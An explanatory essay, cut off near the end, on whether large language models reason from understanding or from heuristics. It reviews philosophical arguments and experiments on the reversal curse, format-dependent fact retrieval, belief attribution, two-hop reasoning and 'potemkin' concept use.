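# Do large language models reason from understanding or from heuristics, and can consistency tell?

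## What would it mean for a language model to understand?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems run on such models. In May 2026, a language model from OpenAI, built for reasoning, solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Even so, language models still fail questions that look like easy variants of ones they get right. Some researchers think the correct answers come from understanding, while others think they come from shortcuts that usually work. Part of the disagreement is over what would count as understanding.

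A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts that list through many layers of arithmetic based on the surrounding tokens. The numbers for "bat" may at first fit both the animal and the sports equipment, then change to fit only the equipment if "baseball" came earlier. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an automatic procedure works through enormous amounts of text and adjusts the model's billions of internal settings to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to its probabilities,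 adds it to the text, and repeats.

Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses and on people's ratings of its outputs. A reasoning model goes through one more stage, in which it learns to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The idea came from a 2022 discovery that older models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the user asked them to "think step by step". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI's o1 in 2024 was the first model trained to do this automatically. Developers can reward such a model whenever its final answer is checkable and right. The chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens, which the model takes as input when it generates the next ones.

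The names "reasoning model" and "chain of thought" assume an answer to the question in dispute. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). McDermott argued that a researcher who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has begged the question, and will probably fool himself before anyone else. The researcher should instead label it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anybody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

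Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, point out that benchmarks also have wishful names. "General Language Understanding Evaluation", for example, implies that a high score requires understanding. Their counterexample is BERT, an early language model from Google, which came close to human scores on a test of arguments. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model must choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The argument needs the first statement, which makes the car thief a felon. But researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct choice across the dataset, whatever the argument was about. When they added negated versions of the items, so that these words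 no longer favoured either choice, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

A heuristic here means a rule tied to surface cues that often gives the right answer but does not depend on what makes the answer right. Understanding a fact or concept means being able to draw the conclusions it supports in new contexts, and to revise those conclusions together when a premise changes.

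### Boiling water in La Paz

Suppose a model, when asked directly, states that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. It has standalone knowledge of the fact. Now suppose someone is cooking pasta in La Paz, high in the Andes. The air pressure is lower there, and water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. The boiling water will stay below 100 °C however high the flame, and the pasta will take longer to cook because the water is cooler. A pressure cooker helps because it traps steam, which raises the pressure and the boiling point. All three conclusions follow from one relation between pressure and boiling point.

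A model could get some of this right without having learned how altitude, boiling point and cooking time are related. Many cookbooks include the advice that food takes longer to cook at altitude. A model that had learned only this association would correctly predict a longer cooking time for the pasta, but might still give the water's temperature as 100 °C, because "boiling" and "100 °C" appear together in so much text. The two answers are inconsistent, because the pasta would not take longer to cook if the water were at 100 °C.

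The difference is clearer when a premise changes. If the kitchen were sealed and pumped up to sea-level pressure, the water would boil at about 100 °C again and the pasta would take as long as it does at sea level, even though the kitchen is still in La Paz. A pressure cooker would still speed up the cooking, because it raises the pressure above that of its surroundings. Two of the conclusions change and one stays the same, and a rule that links altitude to slow cooking doesn't show which.

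Functional intelligence means getting correct results by any process, with or without understanding. A printed chart of pasta times for every city would serve a cook in La Paz well, though it wouldn't cover the sealed kitchen. Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2022 review, says in Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, relies on complex statistical associations that nobody can spell out but that seem to work. She also wants models to be right for the right reason, so that people can trust them when their results are hard to check.

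### Three standards for understanding

People who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether it understands. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula leaves out air friction, which the measurements include, so on one test LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%. Two people who know all this could still disagree about which program better understands falling objects.

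If understanding consists in correct behaviour, LOOK-UP wins that test, but it loses when asked about a time that is not in its table. Anyone who defines understanding by behaviour therefore has to specify which behaviour counts. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers usually treat a benchmark score as evidence of some wider ability, not as the whole of understanding. That evidence weakens once developers tune a system to do well on the benchmark.

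A more demanding standard requires a grasp of inferential connections. Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand something is "to see how things are connected", and James Woodward explains this "seeing" as the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" The sealed kitchen question has that form. Chen and colleagues class this as another kind of ability, and they are right that it is one, because an outsider can test it by asking questions. But it requires whole groups of answers to fit each other and change together. The definition of understanding given above sets this standard, as do proposals to define understanding by the bets that a system would accept.

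The remaining standard concerns the internal process. By this standard, EQUATION has a better claim to understanding than the table even when both print the same number, because it contains the dependence of distance on time, which the table contains only implicitly, if at all. The philosopher Ned Block drew the same contrast for conversation by imagining a machine that takes its replies from look-up tables. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a version of this standard for neural networks, which include language models. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link to the thing itself, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current systems often meet this condition but fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because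 what they learn unifies different phenomena only weakly.

The difficulty with a process standard is specifying which internal properties matter. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who constantly misapplies it. Few people would say that person understands the law. To count as understanding, an internal representation has to help produce the answers, and finding out whether it does depends at least partly on examining those answers.

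None of this settles whether a model has conscious experience, which some philosophers think understanding requires. Someone who knows that the Sun is over a million times the size of the Earth can still gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, and perhaps a being without experience could never gain that. But there is no accepted way to measure experience, and the questions about La Paz have the same right answers whether or not the one answering feels anything, so consciousness is a separate question here.

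### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against machine understanding is older than language models. Searle (1980) made it in *Minds, brains, and programs*, in response to claims about programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate it, but any reader can tell that he didn't, and the programs could give the same answer. Some of their admirers concluded that the programs literally understood the story.

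Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to those he receives. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands out answer the questions as well as a native speaker would. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports the argument's wider conclusion that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

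The systems reply is that the whole system understands, including the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, even if the man alone does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every calculation in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still would not know that the story was about hamburgers. Defenders of the reply can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle responds that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", and that crediting it with understanding just because its answers are good assumes what is in dispute.

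Searle has a point about the burden of proof, but his own inference from the man to the system is no safer. The man's failure to find any understanding of Chinese in himself shows that he has none, but not that a process running inside him has none, and someone who accepts the systems reply will see no reason to grant that. For language models, Searle's stipulation that the room's answers are perfect matters more. The man could correctly answer every question about La Paz, including those about the sealed kitchen, and Searle's verdict would be the same. His argument is therefore against the idea that good answers, or the program that produces them, could ever be enough for understanding, and it gives no reason to expect a model to get the thermometer question wrong.

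### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) make an argument that leads to predictions. They distinguish form, the observable side of language, such as marks and sounds, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means recovering that intent. They argue that because intents concern things outside language, a system exposed only to form has nothing from which to learn the relation.

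Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is superb at statistics, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for advice, the octopus can only give a reply that suited similar-sounding messages, something like "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, she is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller think it would give itself away at this point.

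They argue that more text would not help the octopus, because people keep saying new things about a changing world and it would have to memorise an endless list of messages and replies. They accept that extra signals could help. Photographs paired with captions, or computer code paired with examples of its expected output, carry some information about what lies beyond the form.

The strong version of the prediction has failed. In an appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". The results included seven, six and ten. They judged the problem to be beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, replies that small networks of the same general design have since learned to add whole numbers. Guerzhoy argues that the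 prediction went wrong because a learner does not have to memorise pairs of messages. It can look for the simplest account of the world that would explain them, much as Kepler worked out the motions of planets he could not touch, largely from Tycho Brahe's observations. An octopus could start by noticing that the islanders' talk changed with the tides.

Only the part of Bender and Koller's argument that concerns definition survives. Text often describes how water boils at a lower temperature when air pressure is low, and how pasta then takes longer to cook, so a learner confined to text could in principle pick up the connection and predict the thermometer reading correctly. But under their definition, whether its word "hot" is about heat depends on contact with something outside language, which no score on a cooking quiz could establish. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to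 today's models, since they also learn from human ratings and often from images.

### Is a model "just" a predictor?

Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. One camp pointed to the models' performance, while the other held that fluent text fools people, as it had in the 1960s, when some users believed that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, understood them.

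Mitchell and Krakauer themselves held that human understanding rests on concepts, which they described as compact mental models of cause and effect. These mental models need little data and let a person work out what would happen if something changed. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that language models lacked these abilities apart from "limited sparks", but they were describing the systems of 2022, and applying that judgment to the systems of 2026 would require new evidence. They also asked whether it would still make sense to call correlations shortcuts if an enormous web of them produced abilities "functionally equivalent to human understanding", a question that remains relevant. They left open the possibility that this would be a new, nonhuman form of understanding. They warned that any test might contain correlations that people cannot see but a large model can exploit, which is a reason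 to examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that newer models, too, only appear to reason. It concentrates on abduction, the step from an observation to a plausible cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. Asked why a car will not start on a cold morning, a model will suggest a weak battery or thick oil, then pick the battery as likelier. Floridi and colleagues hold that the model is reproducing a pattern from the many such explanations people have written, not inferring a cause. In their view, it predicts the word "fire" without inferring a real fire, as a person who sees smoke would. Models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests, but Floridi and colleagues reply that the training data may have included many similar problems, and that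 models can fail when a problem has a twist unlike any of these. Subbarao Kambhampati similarly describes what reasoning models do as "approximate retrieval". Floridi and colleagues say that the chain of thought in these models is more token completion, done on a hidden scratchpad.

That last point is true but doesn't prove much, because the way a program outputs an answer doesn't show how it chose that answer. EQUATION could print its result one digit at a time and still compute the distance from the formula. The claim about twists is much more useful because anyone can test it, but the studies that Floridi and colleagues cite for it mostly concern older models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

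Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that a simple objective need not produce a simple system. They compare calling a model "just a next-token predictor" to calling human beings "just next-child producers". Evolution selected only for reproductive success, yet it produced animals that do many other things. There is even reason to expect a complex system from training on text, because people with aims and beliefs wrote most of it, and a model that captured something of those aims would predict their words better. "Next-token predictor" is also an outdated description, given the later stages of training. They reject the phrase "just a machine" as well. Defining thinking as human settles the dispute before anyone has examined a model, and biologists made progress with animals by refusing to settle the question by definition.

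Hussain and colleagues do not argue that models think, and they exempt Searle and Bender and Koller from their criticism because those critics say what they think is missing. Keller and Eisenmann adopt the point about simple objectives and also object to all-or-nothing verdicts. Some critics find a task that people manage and models fail, and infer that models lack the whole capacity, although people have such capacities to different degrees. The objection should apply to enthusiasts as well. A model might connect air pressure with the thermometer but not with how a cake rises, and neither result would justify a conclusion about understanding in general.

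Training rewards a correct prediction whether it comes from a heuristic or from understanding. For example, a model can predict the next word in a cookbook for mountain towns by storing the pairing of altitude with longer cooking times, or by computing something that works like the relation between pressure and boiling point.

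## If a model knows a fact, can it use that fact in any context?

A model has to combine the boiling point of water with other facts to predict the thermometer reading in La Paz. An easier test changes only how the model is asked for a fact. Researchers have asked for the same fact backwards, as an entry in a list, in the middle of a story and as one step of a longer question. Language models often pass one version and fail another. Some failures happen because the model lacks a connection between two things, and others because it doesn't use a connection it has.

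### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named in 2023. They trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". A model that had learned this sentence could complete it when given the name, but could not say who directed the film. The curse applies to facts learned in training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models use information much more flexibly when it is in the prompt.

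Part of the cause is that ordinary training rewards the model only for predicting what comes next. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" learns to produce "Bob" after "Alice's husband is", but that sentence doesn't train it to produce "Alice" from "Bob". In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the network design behind most language models. They proved that after training on husbands only, the network gives the right wife the same score as every other candidate. They then added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which reveal nothing about who is married to whom. In the small network, this is enough to give the right name the highest score. In a pretrained model with a billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), success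 on reversed questions rose from near zero to 50%. The proof assumes that the network represents "husband" and "wife" numerically as exact opposites, which is at best roughly true of real models.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the problem to names. They trained transformers on facts in which each person and each relation was a single symbol instead of a name made of words. The networks were trained on both directions of the facts about one group of people but only one direction of the facts about another, and were then tested on the missing direction. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranks first. So transformers can learn reversal, but they fail when the same kind of fact is written as ordinary text. Wang and Sun suspect that a network represents a person one way when it reads the name and another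 way when it is about to write it, so that what it learns using one representation does not carry over to the other. They also suspect that people with similar names get mixed up during training. In support of this second explanation, a network they designed to learn reversal from names did worse as more people shared a first or last name.

Other remedies train a model to fill in blanks, which makes it predict earlier words from later ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two such methods, one on BERT and one on Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 4 billion parameters. On the invented celebrities, BERT then answered 86.4% of reversed questions and Gemma 45.0%, compared with close to zero after ordinary training. But when the researchers never blanked out the name that came first in a sentence, both models scored 0%. To answer the reversed questions, the models had to practise producing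 "Daphne Barrington" from the film, which is essentially the same task.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared each model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish the difference between these two representations from the difference between those of two unrelated facts. The most likely explanation is that the model had stored the fact and its reverse as separate one-way facts. However, the classifier could detect only linear relations, so the two could still be linked in a nonlinear way.

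A model can answer quiz questions about who directed a film equally well whether it stores one fact that works in both directions or two separate facts, one linking the film to the director and the other linking the director to the film. The difference would matter if somebody else turned out to have directed the film, because correcting one of the separate facts could leave the other in place, and understanding requires both to change.

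### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A model may also fail when only the wording of a question changes. It may have learned the fact too weakly, or it may never have learned to respond to that wording. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee separated these explanations by training models in two stages.

Jang and colleagues got most of their detailed results by training Pythia-410M, a small open model, on made-up countries and capitals. One copy of the model first saw 1,000 capitals only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." A second copy saw the same capitals in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B"). Both copies then went through identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all as statements. The researchers asked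 for these new capitals in various ways. Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen in training, the statement-only copy got 0.0% right and the five-form copy got 97.7%.

Both copies had the same second stage, so the difference has to come from the first. The five-form copy had learned how to respond to a type of request before it learned the facts. The choice of practice facts mattered surprisingly little. The model retrieved 90.0% of the new capitals from the list entry after a first stage about currencies, and 63.9% after a first stage that paired every country with the wrong capital. The statement-only copy stayed at zero even with four times as much second-stage training.

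The 97.7% figure makes the transfer look broader than it was, since the list entry is almost the same as the label "Capital of A: B" with a hyphen in front. On "X's capital is", which is much less like the five trained forms, the five-form copy reached only 16.5%, against 3.9% for the statement-only copy. Jang and colleagues also tried sixteen other request forms and found that success depended on the last few words before the answer. When only one of those words matched the training sentence, retrieval was about 2%, and when four matched it was 97%. This is how a heuristic behaves, because a surface cue determines whether the answer appears even though X has the same capital in every case.

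To find out what the failing request lacked, Jang and colleagues examined the hidden state just before the answer, meaning the numbers the model has computed at that position partway through its layers. They prompted the statement-only copy with the list entry and replaced this hidden state with the one that "The capital of X is" produces. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%.

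The transplanted numbers did not need to contain the answer, since a hidden state from a question about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did one from a question about a currency (94.6%). Most of the effect came from a single adjustment, which Jang and colleagues obtained by subtracting the hidden state after "The value of X:" from the one after "The value of X is". This adjustment contains nothing about capitals, yet adding it to the failing list entry raised accuracy to 92.1%. The model must already have stored the capital but did not produce it when given the list entry alone.

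The same adjustment also works during training. Jang and colleagues again trained a model on plain statements, but shifted its hidden state towards the one that another form of request produces. They then tested the model without altering its hidden state. Its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after training with a random shift.

These were small models learning invented facts, and the effect is weaker in models that were already trained on many request forms. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model from Alibaba, got 60.3% of the list entries right without any help. A commercial chatbot probably wouldn't fail because of a hyphen and a colon. The experiment matters more for showing how little a failed question can prove, since a model could score 0.0% here and still have learned nearly every fact.

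### Does a model store a fact once?

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for a similar separation in the normal training of larger models. They used the 7-billion and 32-billion parameter versions of OLMo 3, whose developers publish copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They asked for each of 230 real facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true.

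In a database, every query about the capital of France reads the same record. If a language model worked like this, a fact that it had learned for one format should be available in every other format that it could handle. Elhelo and colleagues call this co-emergence. Let E(f, t) be the first saved copy that reliably retrieves fact f in format t. Let E(f, other) be the first copy that retrieves f in any other format, and E(t) the first that is competent in format t at all. A single shared record predicts that

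E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t)).

Suppose the 40th copy of a model can answer an open-ended question about France's capital, and the 60th is the first that can handle multiple-choice questions. Then the 60th copy should pick Paris from a list of options.

The prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it in the smaller model, and in 50.3% of cases in the larger one. These rates depend on the definitions Elhelo and colleagues chose. They counted a fact as retrieved when the model's probability for the right answer, averaged over ten wordings and adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, the larger model's failure rate dropped to 33.5%, though on fewer cases. They counted a model as competent in a format once it retrieved a quarter of the facts in that format, which is a low threshold. They also counted a fact as a failure if the model retrieved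 it late, even if the finished model could retrieve it in both formats.

We would expect some of these failures from a person too. Someone may recognise Canberra in a list of options but be unable to name Australia's capital unaided. Facts the models had learned for formats such as multiple choice carried over to formats other than true-or-false only 3% to 42% of the time, depending on the pair of formats. Facts they had learned to produce unaided carried over 40% to 90% of the time. The failures in this second group are harder to explain this way, because a model that can name the capital has the information it needs to pick it from a list.

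Elhelo and colleagues also searched for the parameters behind each fact in each format, this time in four finished models with up to 27 billion parameters. They looked for a small set that the model needed for that fact in that format and for nothing else they tested. In a 7-billion-parameter model, switching off the set for a country's official language cut accuracy in the target format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format. So the model has parameters that serve one fact in one format. But the search favored specific sets, and Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute. The model could store the fact in a shared form and use separate parameters to retrieve it in each format.

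### Facts inside stories and beliefs

Language models can be worse at recalling a fact when the question doesn't name its subject, as often happens in conversation. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) compared direct questions about 1,742 facts with short stories that require the same facts. Instead of asking for the capital of Germany, a story might have Alex arrive in Germany and head for the country's political capital, then ask which city Alex goes to. Across nine open models and five languages, accuracy was generally lower with the stories. It fell most for capitals, company headquarters and people's native languages, and only slightly for continents, perhaps because there are so few to choose from. In English and Chinese, accuracy rose with the stories for questions about who makes a product. Larger models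 mostly lost less accuracy. The largest had only 12 billion parameters, so the problem may be minor in today's best models.

Models also make the opposite mistake of using a fact that has no bearing on the answer. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), which includes questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got this right 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% when X was false. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT, "I believe humans use only 10% of their brains," then asks what percentage the user believes humans use. ChatGPT replies that the idea is a myth.

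Zou's explanation is that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to. A later version of the study, covering 24 models and summarised in Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), suggests a narrower problem. Models released since GPT-4o were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. But when the belief was somebody else's ("Mary believes that…"), their accuracy fell by just 1.6%. These models can evidently distinguish a belief from the truth, but with users they seem to default to correcting mistakes.

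Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this idea on ten open models. When the user wrote "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The difference was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims than for false ones. For "believe" and three similar expressions, telling the models not to check the claim raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while telling them to check it lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

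Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can report a belief but confuse that task with checking a fact. Their explanation is convincing for most of the errors, because the instruction taught the models nothing about beliefs. It does not explain the one-fifth of answers that were still wrong. Nguyen and Salim also did not test the leading closed models.

### Combining two facts

"In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" is a two-hop question. A model needs to know that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that he was born in 1946, and it has to use the first fact to find the second. Reasoning models can write "Steven Spielberg" in their chain of thought and continue from there, so researchers turn the chain of thought off to test whether a model has connected the facts internally.

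A right answer may come from a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson's name and "United States" appear together in so much text that a model could guess correctly without knowing the year, so they left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by training models on invented facts. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without a chain of thought, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

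*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested large open models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, with reasoning switched off, and kept only questions for which the model knew every separate fact. From memory, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. They answered 100% when the prompt contained the facts, with invented names, among sixteen irrelevant chains of facts. At four hops or more, accuracy from memory was 12% or less.

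Having the facts in the prompt does not always help. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network as a list of links. The models named a direct neighbour of a given point almost every time, but they named a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Models also seem to need a great deal of training to chain facts in a prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The models were given three people's birth years and told which other people were born in the same years. When asked for the birth year of one of those others, the best model was right about 50% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. With 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, most of that advantage disappeared.

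A model can know both facts needed for a two-hop question and still fail to answer it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced this failure in a small transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of them in two-hop combinations. The network solved new combinations only if the second fact had already appeared in two-hop training; otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training lasted. Zhang and colleagues found that the network still worked out the intermediate answer (Spielberg, in the *Jaws* example), but its later layers had never been trained to look up the second fact from an intermediate answer. Training just those layers to do so, without any two-hop questions, raised accuracy substantially.

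Zhang and colleagues also got good results by running the signal through the same layers twice, so that the second step could reuse what the network had learned for the first. This result may not carry over to real language models, which learn to predict every token of a text, not just answers. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built looped networks that answered unfamiliar two-hop questions almost perfectly when trained only on answers. When one of these networks was trained to predict every token, its accuracy on the same questions rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

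### A missing connection or an unused one?

If a change that adds no information about the fact produces the right answer, the model already had the connection. Jang and colleagues' adjustment to the hidden state does this, and so does the instruction not to check a user's belief. The reversal curse mostly looks like a missing connection, because the known remedies change the training. In the one-layer network of Ma and colleagues, learning who Alice's husband is does not make Alice a more likely answer to the reversed question.

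The failures on two-hop questions are somewhere in between. A model that writes down "Steven Spielberg" and then gives the birth year makes the link between *Jaws* and 1946 while answering, from two facts it already had. This may not matter to a user who sees only the final answer, but it makes success with a chain of thought weak evidence of how the model has organised what it knows.

Chain of thought also seems to help with facts that are tied to one format. Elhelo and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B with questions about which country a landmark is in. They switched off the parameters the model uses to recall a fact in one format, then asked for the fact in that format. Direct answers lost 20% to 72% of their accuracy, while answers after a chain of thought lost only 12% to 30%. When they instead switched off the parameters for a different format, direct answers lost at most 8%, but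 answers after a chain of thought lost 11% to 31%. Apparently, written reasoning lets the model recall the fact using parameters for other formats.

People's recall, like a model's, can depend on the form of a question. Elhelo and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s that found people remember better when the test resembles the way they learned the material. Still, it is hard to imagine a person who can complete "The capital of X is" nearly every time but can hardly ever complete "X's capital is".

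Failing to use a known connection can also be a failure of understanding. A colon has nothing to do with capital cities, so a model that fails because of one has only a retrieval problem. In the La Paz example, the model misses the altitude, which does affect the answer. If it says the water is at 100 °C and corrects itself once someone mentions air pressure, it already knew that pressure affects the boiling point. But it needed the hint to notice that pressure mattered here, which was the difficult part.

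## Can a model define a concept correctly and fail to apply it?

A concept such as "haiku" is a rule that covers any number of cases, including poems nobody has written yet, whereas "Paris is the capital of France" is a single fact. We usually expect a person who can define a haiku to be able to recognise one and write one. Language models sometimes define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when it tried to write in that scheme, the lines that should have rhymed didn't. When asked, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

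*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure a potemkin, after the facades known as Potemkin villages. A potemkin occurs when a model passes a test that would show that a person understands a concept, but uses the concept wrongly.

### Why an exam can work for people but not for models

A few exam questions can test whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define it incorrectly and write haikus with the same error. We also infer broader understanding from single remarks in conversation. The philosopher Cheryl Chen points out in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that when someone says "It's raining", we assume they know about weather.

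Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a set of definitions. Let X be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that might be haikus. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l the set that language models might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of texts for which the following is true:

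if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, any person who judges everything in S correctly must have understood the concept.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. Some know the correct 5-7-5 pattern, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and some think any three-line poem counts. Only the first group would accept "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" as the definition, so that definition is a keystone by itself. Now suppose a model accepts the definition but also accepts a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku. None of the three groups would give both answers. The model has passed the keystone without having the correct interpretation, f\*, so the 5-8-5 poem is a potemkin.

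An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (F_l = F_h). If models can misunderstand in other ways, a model could pass without understanding the concept. Its score would still predict how well it would answer more questions of the same kind, but not how well it would use the concept in other tasks.

### Testing 32 concepts

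Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The test covered 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. They used definitions as the initial test of understanding and judged 94.2% of the models' definitions correct. They then counted how often models failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

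In the classification task, the model decided whether something was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as an analogy that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". In the editing task, it changed an example to make it fit the concept or stop fitting it, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku. The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

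The classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 0.55 means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean chance, since a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them right. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, only half of its guesses will be wrong, so doubling the error rate gives the share it didn't know.

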